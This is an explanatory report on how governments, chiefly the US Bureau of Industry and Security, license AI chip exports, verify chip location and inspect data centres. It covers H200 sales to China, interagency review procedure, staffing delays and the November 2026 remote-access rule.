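# How governments divide export licensing, verification technology and inspection for AI chips and training runs

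## What is controlled and which jobs governments must staff

Advanced AI chips are processors designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers install thousands of them in data centres and run them for weeks or months to produce an AI model, a computation called a training run. Governments concerned about who builds the most capable models have begun to control the chips and, more recently, to oversee training runs. The United States' rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), reach furthest because they also apply to many chips that foreign firms make with American technology and trade between foreign countries. The EAR cover dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them.

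The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to control chips rather than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that a government can withhold. Large data centres are hard to hide, and computing power is easy to measure. Frontier training also needs a great deal of computing power, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so controls need the cooperation of few firms, at least at the start of the supply chain.

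### Licensing, verification technology and inspection

A government that wants such controls to work must staff three jobs. Licensing officers decide, before shipment, whether a particular buyer may have a particular quantity of chips. Other staff design, test and maintain verification technology, meaning instruments that produce evidence of where a chip is or what it has been doing. Inspectors go to the site to look.

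The jobs call for different people. A licensing officer reads ownership records and weighs foreign policy, an engineer works on firmware and cryptographic keys, and an inspector needs a visa, access to the building and some knowledge of what fake servers look like. But each depends on the others. An inspector can only confirm that the right chips are in a room if licence and shipping records list which chips should be there. Checking serial numbers alone may not be enough. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server builder Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after the real machines had gone to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a screen and then have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a key stored inside it, a procedure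 called attestation.

"Verification" often covers more than instruments. Avellar and Grunewald use it for any process that establishes with high confidence whether someone has broken the export rules, including paper checks and site visits. They group their methods by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them, or what they are used for. They also list who could carry out each step, often naming the exporter, the chip maker or an independent auditor rather than a civil servant. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. For some jobs, government staff may therefore supervise private firms that do most of the work.

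### One server from design to data centre

One example is a server with eight NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip that NVIDIA designs and a foundry manufactures. Licensing can begin at the manufacturing stage, before there is a finished product to ship. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. Unless the designer has approved or authorised status, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and the foundry or packager must overcome that presumption or obtain a licence. Foundries also report to BIS every quarter on certain chip designers they supply. These requirements matter less for NVIDIA than for an unfamiliar design firm, which might be ordering for someone who could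 not order openly.

The design stage is also the natural place for verification technology. Advanced AI chips already carry unique cryptographic identifiers, and the manufacturer can add location-checking functions through a firmware update, which no agency can easily do itself.

Next the chips go to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Whoever ships the finished machine abroad must determine whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires a licence. Licensing decisions can draw on more information at this stage than at any other, because the sale has a named seller, a named buyer and a purchase order that states the quantity. The seller runs know-your-customer checks to find out who owns the customer and what the customer will do with the goods.

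Some buyers deal directly with NVIDIA or a server builder. Others buy through a distributor, which makes the chips harder to trace. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, mostly supply resellers, which are numerous, small and scattered worldwide. A company higher up the chain is not liable for what a reseller does unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, which means moving the chips to a place, user or use that the authorisation does not allow. But warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask, and a seller may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law. BIS can fine it on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment, an extradition and usually a cooperative foreign government. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through this network is not feasible. They would limit documentary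 checks to confirming that US companies and their subsidiaries do not themselves sell to prohibited customers. This seems realistic but leaves a good deal uncovered.

Instruments do not help at the reseller's warehouse either. In the leading proposal for location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because signals travel at a limited speed, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so until someone installs and connects it, the only evidence is shipping papers and what an officer can see by opening the box.

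All three jobs are possible at the data centre. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with records, the chips can respond to location checks, and the operator's logs record how much computing each customer received. Licensing may also be needed again if the server changes hands or the operator starts using it for something else.

### Export, re-export and transfer

US rules have different terms for these movements. Sending the server from California to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to another foreign country is a re-export, and passing it to a new user or putting it to a new use inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Any of them can require a US licence. The end user is the party that finally receives and uses the item, not the shippers and resellers along the way. The end use is what that party does with it.

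End user and end use are harder to identify in a data centre than with most goods, because one company can own the servers while another, perhaps on a different continent, runs programs on them, an arrangement known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changed that for large amounts of computing supplied to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older ones used AI.) An operator may now need a licence to begin serving such customers on that scale, even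 if its servers have been in place for a year and it took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Measuring a chip and measuring a training run

Deciding which chips to control takes a number. The US control list has an entry for advanced computing chips, 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote in simpler form, and the measure that goes with it is total processing performance (TPP):

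TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For the most powerful form of the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. According to an earlier data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the asterisk means that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, or 1,979 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. A designer therefore gains nothing under this measure by quoting the speed at another precision.

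TPP adds up across chips, so our eight-chip server has a total of about 127,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's application rules require licence applicants to state the total for each item they want to ship. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for remote access at 12 million, which equals 758 H100s at 15,832 each, or 95 such servers. This agrees with the figure of about 750 chips that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from TechCrunch. The match suggests that we were right to halve the data-sheet speed, because with sparsity included the threshold would be about 380 chips.

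A training run needs another measure, because TPP describes what a chip could do in a second and a run lasts for months. The usual one is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Avellar and Grunewald give the calculation that a cloud provider would make for each customer:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

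Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the program achieves. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Together they do about 8 × 10^18 operations a second and would take about 146 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 750 H100s, the same run would take over five years. The total of 10^26 operations was once a legal threshold in the United States. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS used it in January 2025 to decide which models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would need an export licence.

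An officer can work out TPP from a data sheet before anything ships. FLOP depends on how hard and how long somebody used the chips, and those records belong to the data centre operator. An operator that did not measure utilisation can assume a standard value or estimate one from power consumption, so the figure will often be rough. A customer can also split its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Even a small total does not prove that the purpose is harmless. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

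### Why the work is hard to divide

There are a great many H100s and each does the same work as any other, so a diverted chip looks like a lawful one until someone checks its serial number or key against a list. Licensing officers, engineers and inspectors would all need to use that list, but at present it barely exists. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show total shipments over time but not what is in a building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One category of approved data centre did have to keep them and report twice a year, but BIS abolished that category in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

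Companies can also use controlled chips in another country without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in these countries. Some of the chips probably also went to China illegally. In the rental cases, an inspector would have found every server at its declared location, so someone also needed to check the customer list by reading contracts and usage logs.

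The training run is the hardest item to control through export licensing, because it never crosses a border as goods. A developer can train a model inside one country, on chips that are lawfully there. The United States tried to license the export of the resulting model files in a January 2025 framework, but BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed it. BIS does maintain that Americans who help to train a model may need a licence if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in an embargoed country. Outside such cases, an export agency has little to act on, and domestic AI regulators oversee the run. The European Union, for instance, sets its threshold for the largest models in FLOP and enforces it through its AI law, separately from export control.

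The table sets out which body leads each job. Outside the United States, the bodies that license dual-use exports in general also license chips, and the inspecting bodies mostly have powers over traders on their own territory. The table says "none identified" rather than "none" because research agencies may well fund some of the work without anyone being in charge of it. In the United States, chip makers are developing verification technology themselves, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would have the Commerce Department require it. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, with no mention of inspection visits.

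| Government | Licensing | Verification technology | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security | None identified (chip makers develop it) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| European Union | Member states' licensing authorities | None identified | Member states' customs and enforcement authorities |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit | None identified | HM Revenue and Customs |
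| China | Ministry of Commerce | None identified | Ministry of Commerce |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | None identified | None identified |
| Singapore | Singapore Customs | None identified | Singapore Customs |
| Malaysia | Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | None identified | None identified |

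## Reviewing a licence application in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences to export controlled chips, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications and contest the result. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), gave them that right and set up a hierarchy of committees to settle disagreements. Part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, has the same steps and the same overall limit of 90 days.

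Suppose NVIDIA applies to sell 75,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. The H200 is a successor to the H100 and has more memory. Under the US terms, each approved customer could buy up to 75,000, according to *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report of 14 May.

### What the application must contain

Before 2026 this application would almost certainly have failed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed such sales under a presumption of denial. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, put the decision into effect by moving the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000,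 about a third above the H100's 15,832, and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within both limits.

The change covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. If NVIDIA shipped the same chips to China from a warehouse in Singapore, or sold them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the presumption of denial would still apply. To get case-by-case review, NVIDIA also has to certify several things about the American market, the customer and the chips.

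NVIDIA must show that the Chinese order will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or better chips for American users. NVIDIA supplies the evidence from its own data. BIS would find the claim about foundry capacity hard to check, because it concerns what a factory would have made without the Chinese order.

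Export volume is also capped. The total TPP of H200s exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of those shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single model, this is the same as comparing the number of chips. The cap rises as NVIDIA sells more H200s in the United States, because later applications can count those sales. NVIDIA supplies these figures too. BIS can check the figure for China and Macau against export filings, but domestic sales generate no such filings.

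The certifications about the customer are longer. NVIDIA must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the deal may be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to which BIS usually refuses controlled exports, and no such party may have remote access to the chips. NVIDIA also has to send BIS:

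- the customer's know-your-customer procedures
- a description of the physical security at the site
- a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

If the customer rents out computing power, NVIDIA must verify that the customer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Nearly all of this information comes from the customer's own statements, which NVIDIA collects and forwards.

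Only the last certification requires an outside check. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must select and test a representative sample of the chips to confirm that their computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips are no higher than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may have no stake in the deal beyond its fee, and no company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. NVIDIA chooses the laboratory and pays it. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, but the rule has no procedure for approving one beforehand.

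This seems to put the stricter check on the smaller risk. A laboratory can catch a chip that is more powerful than declared, but with a well-known product from a large listed company, the greater worry is who will use the chips, and there BIS relies on paperwork from the buyer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not specify which staff will do so or how often. In the same document, it estimated that the change would lead to about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total. That is 17 minutes per application, which is hard to believe for a form that may include a Chinese cloud provider's customer list.

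### The 25% tariff

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, describes the 25% charge on these sales as a tariff on H200s that enter the United States before going on to China. The January licensing rule does not mention the charge, but it ensures that the chips enter the country, because only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review and the laboratory has to test on American soil. Without these conditions, NVIDIA could have sent the chips straight to Chinese customers from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Instead, they pass through US customs, where the government can collect the charge.

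The chips probably take this detour because the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains that the chips must pass through US territory for the government to take its share legally. Other reports call the charge a 25% cut of NVIDIA's revenue, which would differ from the tariff if the value declared at import differed from the sale price. The tariff is not among the certifications that a licensing officer reviews.

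### The first 39 days

Day 0 is the day BIS registers the application by entering it in its electronic licensing system. If defects in the form prevent registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant, BIS returns the form and the review period does not begin.

BIS then has nine days for intake. Its officers check that NVIDIA has classified the chip correctly and ask for any missing documents. They also review the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. BIS can then return the application if no licence is needed, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the other departments. Under Part 750, BIS should decide without referral where possible. A department can also waive its review of whole types of application that do not interest it. H200 sales to China do not seem to be one of those types. BIS has stated that State, Defense, Energy and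 Commerce all sign off on the final licence conditions, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which reposts reporting by Semafor.

BIS refers the case, with its own analysis, to all the departments at once. Defense mainly reviews items that BIS controls for national security or regional stability, and the H200 rule amends the regional stability controls. State covers both of those grounds, along with missiles, nuclear proliferation, terrorism, human rights-related crime controls and sanctions. Energy focuses on nuclear proliferation, so it has a narrower interest in an internet company's servers unless the buyer has links to nuclear work. The Justice Department reviews encryption and wiretapping equipment, which would not normally include an AI chip. State also chairs specialist groups on missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing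 satellites, but part 750 lists no such group for advanced chips.

A reviewing department has ten days to tell BIS what information is missing, and 30 days in all to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support it. If a department misses the deadline or leaves out the reasons, BIS treats it as having no objection. So if everyone agrees, or those who disagree stay silent, BIS answers our application by about day 39.

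BIS's count of these days can pause, though. It pauses while NVIDIA answers questions or considers conditions that BIS has proposed, and after the ten-day request for missing information until the answer arrives. It can also pause for a pre-licence check, in which US officials try to establish that the buyer is genuine, and while the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods.

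Licence conditions contributed to delays in exporting the H200. In January 2026, the officials working on the terms wanted sellers to identify cloud customers before any chips shipped, and to screen every purchaser of more than a few thousand chips. Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, according to Freedom Bunker. NVIDIA wanted screening to start at tens of thousands of chips. Teter also told the officials that he had attended a meeting with the President about the exports and that "He wants this to go fast." BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions and often change them in response to legitimate business concerns.

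A denial takes longer than an approval. BIS must notify NVIDIA within five days of deciding that it intends to deny the licence, and NVIDIA then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and NVIDIA has another 45 days to appeal.

### Escalation from the Operating Committee to the President

Suppose instead that on day 39 Defense recommends denial while the others recommend approval. The case goes to the Operating Committee, where Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have seats and representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without a vote. The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the members' recommendations, hears the applicant if it wishes to appear, and decides alone, without holding a vote.

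| Latest day | Stage | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Intake | BIS | Decides the case or refers it |
| 39 | Departmental review | Defense, State and Energy | Each makes a recommendation; silence means no objection |
| 53 | Operating Committee | Chair appointed by the Secretary of Commerce | Chair alone |
| 69 | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote |
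| 85 | Export Administration Review Board | Secretaries of the departments, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote |
| 90 | Last day to appeal to the President | President | President alone |

A department that loses at any stage has five days to appeal. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign appeals to the Review Board and the President. A Secretary of Defense is unlikely to do this for a routine case, so most disputes probably end with the Operating Committee's chair. That gives Commerce a considerable advantage, because it appoints the chair, whose decision stands if nobody appeals.

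On the two upper committees, Commerce has only one vote. Clinton gave five bodies a vote, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999. That would leave four voters, and part 750 has no rule for a tie. The departments must settle the case or refer it to the President within the 90 days, but part 750 sets no deadline for the President's decision.

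A department that objected to an H200 licence probably had little reason to take the dispute to the last step, an appeal to the President, because he had announced the sales himself.

### What BIS approved and what NVIDIA shipped

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, to publish the figures for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved about a quarter of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals covered 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Under the 50% cap, companies would have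 had to sell 6.8 million H200s and MI325Xs in the United States to export the full 3.4 million.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals by buyer. NVIDIA was approved to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the car maker BYD. AMD was approved to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, so approvals for each of those two groups totalled 150,000 despite the limit of 75,000.

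Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious national security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals do not necessarily contradict the January rule, which excludes parties on the Entity List and "military end users" as the EAR define them, but does not refer to the Pentagon's list. Defense could still have objected to each of these sales and appealed. BIS's spokesperson responded by citing the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements" and what the spokesperson called the department's long record of transparency with Congress.

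Far fewer chips were delivered than approved, at least at first:

- **March 2026:** NVIDIA was restarting H200 production for China, but its finance chief said that only a small number had approval and that none had yet produced revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).
- **May:** BIS's tables marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Reuters' sources also knew of no deliveries. Chinese firms had held back after guidance from Beijing.
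- **July:** Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, likewise found more licensed buyers and negligible deliveries.
- **August:** Limited numbers reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported on the 21st. He put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but BIS's own tables show 75,000 per approval.
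- **17 November:** NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers for the quarter to 25 October, and announced that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason.

The $2.4 billion covers all of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, including the H200, so we cannot tell from it how many H200s NVIDIA sold. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips, because even if all of it came from them, the price would be only $4,000 each, far too little for a chip of this kind. Perhaps NVIDIA had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the report is wrong.

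By the summer, Beijing was holding up H200 sales more than Washington was. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic processors. According to Engadget, it also reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they had passed through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25%.

### Staff losses and longer waits

Other exporters had been complaining about BIS since well before the first H200 approval. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a spring 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by TTNews, drew on more than 20 anonymous sources familiar with the bureau. It also cited Office of Personnel Management records showing that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024.

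A unit called Export Administration handles licensing. It had 218 employees in the March 2024 budget request. Bloomberg checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and concluded that nearly a fifth of the unit's employees had left. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. The departures included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, according to some of the sources, at least 15 licensing officers. The unit also had no permanent head. The head chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, so an acting official also had to run this second level of escalation.

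Waits for licences grew longer in 2025. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, reported that licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The number of licences processed across all industries fell by roughly 25% that year.

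The same sources described much closer control by senior officials. Early in 2025, managers told licensing officers to suspend all processing. The pause lasted months, according to one person and to photographs of an officer's procedures document. Several people said that Kessler had since insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and had a computer system for doing so. The bureau handles more than a hundred cases a day, and his predecessors rarely intervened in individual ones. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to have a licence approved. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick reportedly also demanded the final say on many decisions.

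Commerce declined to comment, but a person familiar with BIS's operations disputed much of this to Bloomberg. The person attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and partly to a 15% drop in applications. The person also said that the administration had taken more control over the agency's work without causing a backlog, and that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing. A White House spokesman defended the "nimble and hands-on approach" and said that the days of rubber-stamping were over. BIS planned to have 100 more staff by July 2026, though most of the new money in its budget was for enforcement.

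### Interagency review or BIS's own management?

The procedure's four departments and three committees are unlikely to explain the delay. The departments had the same rights and deadlines in 2023, when the average was 38 days, almost exactly the 39 days that an application takes if it goes through departmental review and nobody escalates it. Escalation alone would have raised the average to 76 days only if the typical chip application had gone past the Advisory Committee to the cabinet secretaries, which is implausible for sales to Canada.

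The 38 and 76 days are not quite comparable, though. The first is BIS's average for all goods, and the second is an industry group's average for its members' chip exports to allies. The person familiar with BIS pointed out that such exports need a licence only if the chips could be useful in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. These cases may well be harder than average. Waits probably grew, but they may not have doubled.

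The official explanation could account for the reported 25% fall in volume. If applications fell by 15% and the bureau then lost 43 days of the year to the shutdown, the result would be 0.85 × 322/365, or 75% of the previous year's total. This calculation may count some of the same weeks twice, because the shutdown may itself have caused part of the fall in applications. Even so, the volume figures alone do not prove that BIS was working more slowly.

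The shutdown cannot explain the 76 days, because it began in October and the industry's figure covers January to June. The reported suspension of licensing did fall in those months. Headcount alone is a weak explanation, because with 15% fewer applications and 19% fewer employees, each remaining employee would have had only about 5% more work. Losing the semiconductor director and a number of experienced officers must have slowed reviews more, since a new officer cannot quickly learn which distributors to distrust.

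Kessler's personal review also does not come from the interagency design. The executive order leaves the final decision on licences with the Secretary of Commerce, who can delegate it, so an Under Secretary may well be entitled to review any application. But part 750 has no separate stage for this review and sets no limit on how long an application can wait for it, although a department that does not respond within 30 days loses its right to object.

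The H200 sales are some evidence that management can also speed up reviews. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve those sales faster. Even so, NVIDIA said in a statement to the Associated Press defending its shipments as lawful that review and licensing took "more than half a year". The approvals in the May tables came at most 116 days after the January rule. Unless NVIDIA had applied before the rule, it was probably counting from the President's announcement or including later licences.

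The other departments may still cause part of the delay. They can stop the review clock by asking for information, and every request goes through BIS to the applicant and back. *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, another Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times in November 2026, quoted people who said BIS staff were cut off from their counterparts in other departments, which would slow each exchange. BIS replied that controlling the flow of information is normal in national security work. If those people are right, the interagency stage did become slower, but because of a decision inside BIS.

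On this evidence, instructions from BIS leadership and the loss of experienced staff explain more of the delay than the committees do. A proper test would use data on how many cases went to the Operating Committee and how long each stage took. As of spring 2026, BIS had still not published its annual reports for 2024 and 2025.

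## Writing the rules and listing suspect buyers

The government decides which sales need a licence before a licensing officer opens an application. It can require one for a whole class of goods, uses or countries by amending the EAR, or for a single company by putting it on the Entity List. BIS publishes both kinds of decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In November 2026 the administration used both powers within eight days, and a quarrel between departments over them became public.

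### The End-User Review Committee

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lists its members as Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. Any member can propose a company to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days of circulation unless every member agrees to wait.

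Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. The same committee also approves "validated end users", trusted foreign buyers that can receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve these buyers and a majority vote to remove them.

| Decision | Vote needed |
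|---|---|
| Add a company to the Entity List | Majority |
| Remove a company or change its entry | Unanimous |
| Approve a validated end user | Unanimous |
| Withdraw that approval | Majority |

A single department can therefore keep a company on the Entity List, or keep one from becoming a trusted buyer, but it cannot keep a company off the list if most of the other departments want to add it. Commerce has one vote, like the other departments, whereas in licensing the chair of the Operating Committee decides alone.

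A department that disagrees with the result can appeal it through the same levels as a disputed licence, ending with the President. If a vote produces no majority by the deadline, the case moves up a level automatically. Once a decision is final, it counts as clearance from all the departments, including those that voted against it. BIS then drafts the entry, which skips the usual interagency review of changes to the EAR. The committee has this power only over its lists and can only recommend other changes to the regulations.

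The government can list a company on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register, 2025). In August 2008, BIS widened the grounds for listing and spelled out a listed company's right to ask for removal (BIS, 2008). The request goes to the committee's chair, and all five member departments must agree to it. A company whose request is refused cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

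### What the remote-access rule requires

Listing works on companies that the government can name, while the remote-access rule applies to any data centre in the world that rents enough computing power to the wrong customers. BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must obey it while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

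The rule concerns companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s just exceed.

According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at a data centre. If a Malaysian operator with 2,000 H100s rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another, it is over the limit, although neither customer would have crossed it alone. Moving 400 of the rented chips to a second building would not help if the two sites share their work over a network, because the rule counts "linked data centres" as one. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated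 operators. But if it joined those chips into a single system for a training run, the connection might make the data centres linked.

This threshold is low, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 758 H100s more than five years. The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework that this rule replaces, would have let suppliers send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That limit applied to a year's deliveries, so a recipient could have built up a larger stock over several years, whereas the new one applies to the capacity that restricted customers can use, whenever the chips arrived.

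Computing power counts whether it is provided *to* a restricted company or *for* one. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has in mind a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. A chip supplier may therefore have to ask about its customer's customers and what those customers do for other companies.

### When a supplier "knows"

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also requires suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted companies or individuals own or control any of those customers.

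The lawyers differ on what follows if the data centre cannot or will not answer. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight both read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so the sale needs a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the missing information a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The difference may matter little in practice, because a supplier probably cannot resolve doubts about a data centre's customers without learning who they are. Under either reading, BIS no longer has to show what the supplier knew about those customers, only that the supplier asked and did not get an adequate answer.

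Operators that already have their chips can also need a licence, because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that such a switch could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule has no exception here for data centres run by American companies. It exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. The system may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Since the same chips can do both exempt and non-exempt work, the exemption relies heavily on what the operator and its customer say they are doing.

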